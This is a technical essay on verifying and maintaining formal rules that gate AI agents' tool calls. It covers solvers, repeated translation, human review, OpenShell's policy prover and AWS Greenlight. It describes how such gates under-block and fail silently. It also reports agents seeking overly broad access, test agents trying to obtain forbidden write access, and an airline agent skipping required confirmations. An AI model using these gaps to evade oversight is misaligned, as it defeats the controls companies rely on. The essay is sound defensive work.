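Both rules can be true at once, as long as nobody is denied boarding on a flight that then leaves without them. A solver that only looks for some situation satisfying every rule will therefore find one and report no problem. A test case with such a passenger revealed the conflict, because the service classified the situation as impossible. The solver would also have found the conflict if it had checked each pair of rules with opposite conclusions to see whether both conditions could hold together.

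The service itself checks for contradictory rules, unused variables and unconnected groups of rules. An unused variable may mean that the model defined a concept but left out the rule that needed it.

Taken separately, both refund formulas pass all of these checks. The solver compares rules with rules and never receives the sentence they came from.

### Translating the text more than once

If a model translates a sentence into a formula several times and the results differ, the sentence may be ambiguous. A solver can check whether the formulas are logically equivalent, so that those that differ only in how they are written count as the same result.

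In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) applied this to 64 safety rules for configuring AWS's cloud services. For 44 of the rules, all translations were equivalent. For the other 20, they had an expert decide which formula was right, after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations to see what AWS accepted. In five of those 20 cases, the most common translation allowed a violation.

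One of the rules requires logging for all "methods" (types of request) that a web service accepts. Ten translations of this rule fell into four groups. The largest, with four translations, required logging for every configured method, so a service with no configured methods passed. A group of three also required at least one configured method. The solver showed that these two groups differed only on whether a service may have no configured methods. AWS treats a service with no logging configured as a violation, so the group of three was right.

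Acar and Goldweber replace the vote with a search. The solver orders the formulas by strictness, and the search starts with the strictest. At each step, a language model decides whether the extra cases a looser formula would allow comply with the original sentence. In the refund example, the search would start with the running-total formula. The model would then decide whether the policy allows an unapproved refund of at most $50 that takes the total above $50. The search keeps the stricter formula unless most of the model's repeated answers are yes.

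A mistaken "no" can therefore cause only over-blocking, while a mistaken "yes" can cause under-blocking. That makes sense for security rules, although a shop may care about both errors. The search returned a safe formula in all 20 cases and the expert's formula in 18.

The method did less well on a larger set of 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three cases in which the model had wrongly accepted a looser formula. In ten others, none of the candidate formulas was strict enough. They count those ten as abstentions, but their software doesn't check the formula it starts from, and they found the problem only by reviewing the results by hand. If those ten count as failures, the total is at least 13 of 152, and it could be higher because they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged.

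#### Agreement between translations of an answer

An and colleagues also use repeated translation, but only for the chatbot's answers. Their service translates the policy once, and people can then correct the result. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the answer into a premise and a conclusion. By default, the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the conclusion follows from the policy.

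The service gives no verdict if the translations disagree, if the text is too long, or if the policy's variables can't express the answer. When translations disagree, it shows a situation that fits one but not the other. If an answer is compatible with the policy but doesn't follow from it, the service gives one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

An and colleagues tested 563 answers about policy documents three times each, which makes 1,689 decisions. They define soundness as

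soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations that must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Service, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three judgements by a model that must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
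| One judgement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

The 99.4% is easy to misread because the measure rewards abstention, as An and colleagues acknowledge. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that the service approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. The single judge with extended reasoning was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals, and it approved more than three times as many correct answers. The formal service was more reliable, but by a much smaller margin than in the soundness column.

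An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a chatbot can revise an answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the service's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service also judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show that all the approved answers were correct.

For an agent's gate, the policy is the part that needs repeated translation, since a tool call already has a name and arguments. Agreement about an answer does not correct the policy's formulas, and people had not corrected them before this test. Some of the ten wrong approvals may therefore come from errors in the policy translation that such agreement could not reveal.

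### Turning the rule back into prose

People who can't read a formula can compare an English version of it with the original sentence. The service that An and colleagues describe produces this version from fixed templates such as "if … then …". The two refund rules might become:

- If the refund amount is greater than 50, then approval is required.
- If the earlier refunds plus the refund amount are greater than 50, then approval is required.

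The wording is clumsy, but it shows how the two formulas differ. A language model would write smoother English but might turn both formulas back into "refunds above $50 require approval". The manager would then approve the sentence without learning which rule the gate enforces.

A template is only as accurate as the names it inserts. In the service, a model writes both the rules and the variable descriptions. The basic-economy rule in *NOMOS* wrongly blocks cabin upgrades, but it would look correct when a template turned it into English because its predicate's name matches the policy's wording.

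### Examples and tests

A test consists of a situation and the decision that someone expects. These three situations are enough for the refund rule, if nobody has given approval:

| Situation | Per refund | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $40 | Allow | Allow |
| One refund of $60 | Block | Block |
| A second refund of $40 to the same customer | Allow | Block |

Most people would think of the first two cases, and both formulas pass them. Only the last case shows which formula is wrong. A large test suite can still lack such a case, so passing many tests is weak evidence that the rule is right.

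An and colleagues have a solver generate tests from the policy's formulas. The solver works out what the formulas imply, and a person says whether that is correct. If the person disagrees, the error must be in the formulas. Tests that people write in ordinary language are harder to interpret, because the service has to translate them first and may translate them incorrectly.

Generated tests still need a source of correct answers. Acar and Goldweber could get some of theirs by deploying a configuration and seeing whether AWS accepted it. For a refund policy, only the people responsible for it can supply the answers, and they may not have considered two refunds of $40 until they see the test.

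### A model as judge

Unlike a solver, a language model can read the policy sentence, so it can detect when a formula leaves out an exception or applies to the wrong people. Its accuracy depends on the question it is asked.

Acar and Goldweber tested two kinds of question on the same model. In their search, the model judged only the difference between two formulas. In the comparison test, it judged whether each formula on its own was strict enough to guarantee what the sentence required, and the software then picked the loosest formula the model had accepted.

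With separate judgements, the chosen formula allowed a violation in five of the 20 cases. In six more, the model rejected every formula, although the right one was among them. In three cases, it accepted a loose formula and rejected a stricter one, which is inconsistent if the stricter formula guarantees everything the looser one does. None of these errors occurred in the search. A company that uses a model as judge should therefore give it a specific difference to judge, such as the second $40 refund, instead of asking whether a whole formula matches a sentence.

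The model can still get the narrower questions wrong. Acar and Goldweber used a solver to compare 30 differences that the model had accepted with the expert's formula. The model was right in 22 cases and wrong in one. The solver couldn't decide the other seven because some of the relevant facts were stated only in ordinary language.

Models can also miss the combined effect of several rules. In an example by An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted that answer, but it is wrong. Admission costs $38.13 after the senior discount and a processing fee, and the visitor can cover $15 of that with credit the park sells for $9. With 10% tax, the visit costs $35.34. The solver found that combination. Both models are old, and newer ones might find it too, but a solver doesn't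 depend on thinking of the right combination.

### The same mistake on both sides

The proof in VeriGuard, the system by Miculicich and colleagues, can't detect a misreading that a model has put into both the code and its contract. Suppose the model reads the refund sentence as a limit on each refund. The contract for the function f could then be:

{x > 0} f {x > 50 ∧ ¬approved → result = deny}

If the code applies the same limit, the proof succeeds for every possible amount, and the second $40 refund still goes through.

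Some details of the design make such shared errors more likely. After the first draft, the model that revises the contract also receives the previous version of the code, so it can copy the code's mistake into the contract. The model that writes the tests receives the code as well. If the proof fails, the system may revise either the code or the contract, so it could remove the disagreement by weakening a correct contract. The user's answers to questions about ambiguities can correct these errors. Without a user, the system will probably keep its initial reading.

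*interwhen* (2026) has a similar limitation. For a refund rule from the τ²-bench shop, it uses a formal definition of a valid payment method and a function that checks whether a payment method is valid, both written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It accepts the function only after proving that the two always agree. The proof catches mistakes in the function but not in the definition. The sentence printed with the example allows refunds to "a gift card", whereas the shop's policy requires an existing gift card. If the definition also omits that condition, the function can accept a made-up card and the proof will still succeed.

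Repeated translation is vulnerable to the same problem, because a sentence that misleads one model often misleads another. If three translators each misread a sentence one time in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand times, but shared mistakes make this more common. The shop's login rule in *NOMOS* won its majority vote even though it would have blocked the login itself. Acar and Goldweber report no accuracy figure for the 44 rules on which all translations agreed, so their results don't show how often a unanimous translation is wrong. They also used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the formulas, judge them and audit the results, and they warn that it could misread a statement the same way in each role.

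Using models from different developers probably helps, but they have learned from much of the same text. It is better to get the expected decisions from someone who hasn't seen the formula. A manager who decides about the second $40 refund can draw on what the shop is trying to prevent, which the sentence doesn't mention.

### How well people read formal rules

Human review assumes that reviewers understand the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested this assumption for linear temporal logic in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), and knew of almost no earlier work on the question. They had the idea after a roboticist made a mistake explaining the notation in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed.

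Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students had taken a university course that covered the notation, and the researchers had all encountered it before.

| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

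The most common writing error was to leave out "always". The rule against cancelling flown tickets shows how much that can matter:

```
Intended:         G(found_flown(r) → G ¬cancelled(r))
Without inner G:  G(found_flown(r) → ¬cancelled(r))
```

The shorter rule forbids a cancellation only at the moment a check finds a flown segment. Since the check and the cancellation are separate calls, the rule would never block anything.

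When reading, many participants confused "weak until" with the ordinary "until", which requires the awaited event to happen eventually. Nine of the 11 students in the last round made this mistake. If "no cancellation until a clean check" used the ordinary "until", an agent that neither checked nor cancelled would break the rule, even if the customer only asked about baggage.

These error rates are probably too high for average formulas, because Greenman and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had produced many misunderstandings. On the other hand, their formulas were much shorter than most policies and described simple objects, such as three coloured lights. The results also don't show how well people would handle Cedar or Datalog, which may be easier to read.

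Participants made fewer mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them, which modestly supports letting a model draft the rules and a person review them. But the participants didn't have a policy sentence beside the formula. A reviewer who does may read the sentence's meaning into the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some reading errors would have disappeared if they had also asked participants for one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Reviewers of an agent's rules could write two such sequences of tool calls for each rule.

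An and colleagues give some evidence that review helps, from correcting the formulas for Ryanair's refund policy. The corrections took several person-hours. On 62 test decisions, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were new, and the reviewers had used some of the others while making corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

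Much of the difficulty came from ambiguity in the policy itself. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but the policy does not specify whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight. Another provision does not specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Even someone who read formulas perfectly would have to ask the airline to resolve either point.

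Reviewing every rule soon becomes impractical. The service turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules, which would take a person about 24 hours to read at one minute each. Sentences with conflicting translations are a good place to start, but reviewers should also sample some whose translations all agree, because they would otherwise miss a misreading that all the translations share.

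## Keeping specifications correct as tools and policies change

A reviewer may confirm that a $500 refund limit matches the shop's policy, and a week later a developer may change the refund tool to take amounts in cents. The rule still compares the amount with 500, so it blocks every refund above $5. A change from cents to dollars would be worse, because a limit of 50,000 cents ($500) would become a limit of $50,000.

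Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles, pero darles libertad completa* (2026) points out that, unlike traditional software, an agent can behave differently when its instructions, model or tools change. A specification can therefore go out of date even if nobody has edited it or the policy.

### What each change does

The effect of a change often depends on whether the gate allows or blocks calls by default. The table covers the case where nobody has updated the rules.

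| Change | Default-allow gate | Default-deny gate | Error when the rules load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer renames a parameter | A prohibition that reads it may stop working: under-blocking | A permit that reads it stops working: over-blocking | Yes, if the gate compares rules with tool schemas |
| A tool gains a parameter | Under-blocking if the parameter matters | Under-blocking if the parameter matters | No |
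| The agent gains a tool | Under-blocking if the tool can do harm | Over-blocking | Only if the gate also looks for tools without rules |
| The policy becomes stricter | Under-blocking | Under-blocking | No |
| The policy gains an exception | Over-blocking | Over-blocking | No |
| The agent works in a different way | Either | Either | No |

The effect of renaming a parameter depends on the gate's design as well as its default. The two versions of the *NOMOS* gate treat a missing argument in opposite ways, so the same change would stop all refunds in one and remove the limit in the other. A load error is much better than either outcome because someone notices it before customers do.

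New parameters are harder to catch because every name the old rule uses still exists. Suppose the refund tool gains an optional currency field. The rule still allows any amount up to 500, so the agent can refund 500 pounds instead of 500 dollars.

A new model can expose existing gaps in a specification. The airline agent that upgraded a ticket to business class and then cancelled it used two permitted calls that an earlier model might never have combined. A new model can also expose rules that are too strict. If it finds a reservation through the customer's profile instead of the usual lookup tool, a rule that requires the lookup will block a legitimate cancellation.

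### Searching for the difference between two versions

When someone edits a rule, a solver can compare the old version with the new one. The most important question is whether any call exists that the new version allows and the old one forbids:

new(c) ∧ ¬old(c)

Progent runs the same check when a model changes the limits during a task. In maintenance, the two versions may be months apart, and the policy's owner can take time to review the result.

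Suppose a shop allows refunds of up to $500, and only to the original payment method. The owner now wants managers to be able to approve larger refunds. Let x be the amount, "original" the condition that the money goes back to the original payment method, and "manager" the condition that a manager has approved the refund. An engineer adds the exception as an alternative to the old rule:

```
(declare-const x Int)
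(declare-const original Bool)
(declare-const manager Bool)
(define-fun old () Bool (and original (<= x 500)))
(define-fun new () Bool (or old manager))
(assert (> x 0))
(assert (and new (not old)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver might return a $600 refund to the original card with a manager's approval, which is what the owner wanted. But it might also return a $40 refund to a different card, also with approval. Because the exception is an alternative to the whole rule, a manager's approval overrides the payment-method condition as well as the limit. The exception also has no upper bound, so an approved refund of $1 million is valid too.

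To find such surprises reliably, the engineer can exclude the intended change from the search. If the owner decides that managers may approve up to $2,000, the intended change is

intended = original ∧ manager ∧ 500 < x ≤ 2000

and the solver looks for a solution to

new ∧ ¬old ∧ ¬intended

With the faulty exception, the solver finds one. The corrected rule is

new = original ∧ (x ≤ 500 ∨ (manager ∧ x ≤ 2000))

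and the same search now has no solution. A search in the opposite direction, old ∧ ¬new, has none either, so no refund that used to go through will now fail. A third search, intended ∧ ¬new, would reveal whether the edit left out part of the exception.

Ordinary tests could easily have missed the mistake. An engineer would probably test $400 without approval, $600 without approval and $600 with approval, all to the original card, and the faulty rule gives the right answer in each case. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) raises this concern about policies that AI agents write or revise, since an agent may produce a policy that fits the existing tests but fails on other inputs. Google addresses this with a tool that uses the solver Z3 to prove properties of conditions written in its Common Expression Language.

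The comparison works only if both versions describe calls in the same terms. If the tool has switched to cents, for example, someone must specify for the solver that the new amount is 100 times the old one. The comparison also doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions share. And if the policy document has changed but nobody has edited the rules, there is no second version to compare.

The solver also cannot determine whether "manager" is true in a particular conversation. If the code behind that predicate accepts a customer's claim to be a manager, the corrected formula will allow the customer a $2,000 refund.

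### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolated sandboxes, applies this kind of comparison to permissions. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program checks an agent's outgoing requests and can allow the agent to read through a service while blocking writes. An agent that works for hours may need access that nobody anticipated, and someone then has to decide whether to widen its permissions. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces formal methods as a way to reason about these changes when there are too many to review by hand.

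OpenShell's policy prover compares a proposed policy with a fixed maximum. In the design draft OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, Z3 searches for an action x such that

candidate(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x)

If one exists, the candidate exceeds what the security team has approved. The reviewer can also see from the solver's answer what is wrong. In a sample message from OpenShell, the problem is that GitHub's command-line program could send data to a repository's administration page.

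A proposal can stay below the maximum and still be too broad. For example, after the gate refuses an agent access to the issue list of one code repository, the agent might ask for access to every repository the company owns. In *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, the collaborator zredlined (2026) proposed measuring how much a change adds to the current permissions. The system could then suggest access to the issue list alone.

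A fixed maximum on an agent's access keeps small changes from adding up to more than the security team accepted at the start. Without one, a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve fifty harmless-looking additions that together give the agent far more access than anyone would have approved at once.

Some policy changes take effect without human review. In a May 2026 design for OpenShell, the agent proposes a narrow permission after a network request is refused (zredlined, 2026). The prover then checks the resulting policy. If it reports no new problems, the system approves the change in about a second, and otherwise the proposal waits for human review. OpenShell treats new access to certain internal network addresses as a problem because cloud providers often make login credentials available there.

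Reviewers of a proposal receive the agent's reason and the formal rule, such as permission to write to one documentation folder. NVIDIA's *policy advisor* tells them to approve the proposal only if the rule matches the access they intend to grant. This is sensible because the agent supplies the reason, but the gate enforces only the rule.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA also tested an AI reviewer against other agents that tried to obtain write access to a protected repository in ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This appears to be the experiment in the companion note to Watson on automatic approval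 for long-running agents.

The result supports having a program check what an AI reviewer approves. But one error in 416 decisions may understate the error rate for harmful proposals, because many of the 416 may have been harmless or easy to refuse. The faulty proposal was also malformed, so a simple format check might have stopped it. A well-formed proposal with the same write access would have been a better test of the prover.

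OpenShell's draft can't check the refund limit, because its solver variables are the program, host, port, network layer, method and path of a request, and don't include a tool's arguments. This version could prove that an agent can't reach the payment service, but not that it can't refund $600. To cover refunds, the developers would have to add the amount and the manager's approval to the model. The maximum can also become outdated, for instance if a company starts keeping customer data in a repository that was previously harmless.

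### Checks before a change goes live

The easiest protection is to compare the rules with the current tool schemas every time the gate starts. *NOMOS* repeats most of its structural checks at this point. They were designed to catch translation errors, but they also detect a renamed tool or argument, because it causes the same mismatch as one that a model has attached to the wrong rule.

The gate also needs a safe response to a faulty rule. NOMOS drops a rule that fails, which is reasonable if the rule could never have worked. But if the rule used to work, dropping it removes a protection the company was relying on. For a tool that moves money, it would be safer to block the tool until someone repairs the rule. The engineer could also keep a list of every reviewed tool and parameter, and have the gate report any tool or parameter not on it. This would catch the new currency field, which a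 comparison of names would miss.

AWS recommends a log-only trial before enabling a policy in AgentCore. The service also checks drafts against the tool schema and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. During a trial of a revised rule, the old version should stay in force so that the company is still protected.

Replay gives a result immediately. An engineer can run both versions of a rule over the same recorded calls and read only those where the results differ. For the manager exception, these should all be refunds between $500 and $2,000 with a manager's approval. If the tool has changed since the calls were recorded, software first has to convert them to the new format.

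Recordings can lack the calls that matter. If managers approve a large refund in one conversation out of 2,000, a random sample of 500 conversations has a 78% chance of containing no such refund. The solver needs no examples, so it checks rare cases better. Replay is better at revealing predicates that never become true, for example because approvals now arrive in a different field.

A company can also save its policy staff's decisions about difficult cases and run them as tests after each change. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes automated help for customers who have written such tests in natural language, although that service checks a chatbot's answers, not tool calls. Tests also become outdated. "A $600 refund is forbidden" was a correct test before the exception, but now it must specify that no manager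 has approved the refund.

### AWS Greenlight

Amazon combined many of these steps in Greenlight, which it released as a preview in December 2026. According to Expansión, AWS's AI and automated-reasoning teams worked on it for 18 months. The fullest description is in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, from which one can reconstruct the process:

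1. The company decides which tools and network destinations an agent may reach. Greenlight blocks the rest by default.
2. The company selects source material, such as procedures, security standards, business data and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
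4. Before accepting a change, staff can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.
5. Once staff have approved the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the gateway of Amazon's agent service or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Either one checks calls outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't alter the rules.
6. Staff can later supply records of recent activity. Greenlight proposes updates, which again need approval.

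The last step sets Greenlight apart from tools that translate a policy only once. If the agent's work has changed, the recent records will contain calls that the old rules didn't anticipate, and the proposals give staff a reason to review those calls. But somebody has to supply the records, and they won't show a policy change that hasn't yet affected the agent's calls.

The preview of blocked calls mainly helps catch rules that block too much, such as a revised rule that stops ordinary refunds. The faulty manager exception blocks nothing new, so it could pass this step unnoticed, even though it lets money go to a different card. The search for paths outside the approved access might also miss it, because the agent is allowed to use the refund tool. A reviewer would also need to see newly allowed calls.

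AWS makes strong claims for the service. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, chief executive Matt Garman says that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. (The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent.) He also says that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), AWS argues that Greenlight's accuracy makes agents trustworthy even for high-stakes tasks.

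A proof can rule out misinterpretation only after the rules are in formal notation. In Greenlight, a language model writes the formal rules, and it can misread a procedure in any of the ways described earlier. Greenlight relies on the employee who approves the draft to catch these errors. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company that plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, so its staff will have trouble reading every draft closely. Neither Help Net Security nor ITWeb gives figures on how often the drafts are wrong.

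Delta Air Lines also plans to use the service to check that its agents follow airline policies. A real airline's experience would be far more informative than another test on τ²-bench, especially if Delta published how many proposed updates its staff rejected and why.

### Learning rules from what agents do

Greenlight also infers rules from earlier agent behaviour, which according to ITWeb catches "nuances that were never written down". Some proposals derive the whole specification from behaviour. If software could learn the rules from recordings, a company could rerun it after each change without an engineer rewriting anything.

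*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns rules during a trial period in which people use the agent normally. For each tool, it groups similar inputs and generalizes them into patterns. For instance, if the agent has sent e-mail to many colleagues, the rule can allow any address at the company instead of listing each person.

The software also builds a graph of permitted sequences. An arrow runs from tool A to tool B if and only if

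B came directly after A in at least one recorded run

Once the trial ends, the gate accepts only calls that match the input patterns and follow an arrow. Each agent has its own rules, so an office assistant that reads documents doesn't get an IT agent's permission to read system files. Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications and report that it detected malicious and misleading inputs while preserving normal operation.

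Such a graph is especially sensitive to change. A new tool has no arrows in the graph, so the gate blocks it until someone records another trial. A new model that performs two familiar steps in the opposite order may also be blocked. Abaev and colleagues allow for periodic updates with new inputs and sequences, but at each update someone must decide which new behaviour to permit.

The recordings can't answer it. Let D be the calls in the recordings and P the calls that the policy permits. Rules that allow exactly D make two kinds of error:

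```
Over-blocking:    P \ D   (permitted, but nobody has done it yet)
Under-blocking:   D \ P   (forbidden, but someone has done it)
```

Generalizing the inputs reduces over-blocking but can allow forbidden calls that weren't in the recordings. Abaev and colleagues avoid D \ P by assuming that no misuse occurs during the trial, and they let staff remove rare or abnormal inputs by hand or by setting a minimum frequency. When violations are common, a minimum frequency can keep them while removing rare legitimate inputs. Suppose a shop records 10,000 refunds, of which three exceeded $500 with a manager's approval and 2,000 went through without the customer's confirmation. A minimum of five occurrences would discard the three legitimate refunds and keep the 2,000 unconfirmed ones.

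Violations can be common in recorded behaviour. The ungated airline agent in the NOMOS tests often made changes without the required confirmation, and software that learned from those recordings would treat skipping confirmation as normal. A "nuance that was never written down" may also be a mistake that nobody has noticed, so someone who knows the policy has to review the rules that Greenlight infers from behaviour.

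#### MetaAct: learning from success and failure

Labels on the recordings provide some of the missing information. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model both failed and successful runs and has it propose rules that separate the two. One test environment, ScienceWorld, simulates science experiments in text. An agent there can end an experiment too early by selecting the object under test before the thermometer, so MetaAct learns a rule that requires selecting the thermometer first.

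The model can't write code. It picks from six kinds of rule, such as "do A once before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details. Fixed software turns the result into a gate g and replays it over the recordings. Three figures determine whether MetaAct accepts the gate:

```
cov(g) = share of failed runs in which g blocks at least one action
eff(g) = share of useful actions that g blocks
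ok(g)  = block rate in successful runs

Accept g if cov(g) ≥ 0.30, eff(g) ≤ 0.15 and ok(g) ≤ 0.10
```

An action counts as useful if it changed what the agent observed and the run succeeded or scored well enough. If the gate fails the test, the model receives the wrongly blocked actions as examples and tries again, for at most three rounds.

The model needs successful runs as well as failed ones to derive rules. In an early trial on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhao and colleagues gave the model only failed runs, and the resulting rules blocked 61.4% of successful runs. Failed and successful runs share many actions, so the model could not identify which actions caused the failures.

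With both kinds of run, the rules worked well. Zhao and colleagues compared them with the same lessons given to the agent as text:

| | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, lessons as text | 70% | about 40% |
| Runs with a violation, lessons as enforced rules | 0% | 1% |
| Change in task score with enforced rules | +10.1 points | +8.0 points |

The violation counts used the same learned rules, so the drop to nearly zero was expected. The higher scores are better evidence because the environments calculate them independently of the rules. The learned rules beat hand-written ones on ScienceWorld (62.1 against 55.3) and came close on WebShop (62.1 against 63.6).

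But an airline couldn't use the method unchanged. In ScienceWorld, a rule is good if it helps the agent finish the experiment. A policy often forbids actions that would help the agent finish, and τ²-bench has passed conversations in which the agent skipped a required confirmation. MetaAct would count those as successes and tend to reject a confirmation rule because it blocks them. The airline would first have to label the recordings by whether the agent followed the policy, which again requires a person or an existing set of rules. Even then, a threshold that tolerates a 10% block rate in successful runs would be too lax for a busy customer-service desk.

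After a rule has fired four times, a monitor in MetaAct checks whether it is still useful and retires it if not. Every long-lived specification could use such a check. Zhao and colleagues couldn't test it, because only two of the 23 ScienceWorld rules reached four uses, and the monitor played no part in the results. Retiring rules this way would also be dangerous for some policies, because a ban on paying strangers may seem useless for months and then stop a theft.

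### Evidence over months and years

The tests of Soteria, NOMOS and MetaAct measure how rules perform on a fixed set of tools and tasks, so they don't show whether a specification stays correct as tools and policies change. Greenlight is too new to have produced evidence of that. *NOMOS* points out that people must write and maintain each of the four gates in a rival system, which moves the bottleneck from the model to the engineer. NOMOS's own compiler reduces the writing, but people still have to maintain the predicates and tables behind the rules.

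If upkeep took ten hours a month instead of the one hour guessed earlier, the work per task would rise from 5 seconds to 37 seconds at 1,000 tasks a month.

Many companies also haven't decided who should do this work. Expansión cites a 2026 survey by SAP LeanIX, a software supplier, in which 98% of organizations had deployed agents or planned to. Only 17% could see how their agents performed and followed rules, and 48% hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for managing them. The survey didn't measure stale rules, but if nobody is responsible, the developer of the refund tool has nobody to tell about the switch to cents.

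For better evidence, a company could record when each tool or policy changed, when someone noticed that a rule no longer fitted, what kind of error the rule caused and how long the repair took. People rarely complain about under-blocking, so the company would also have to check a sample of the calls its gate allowed.
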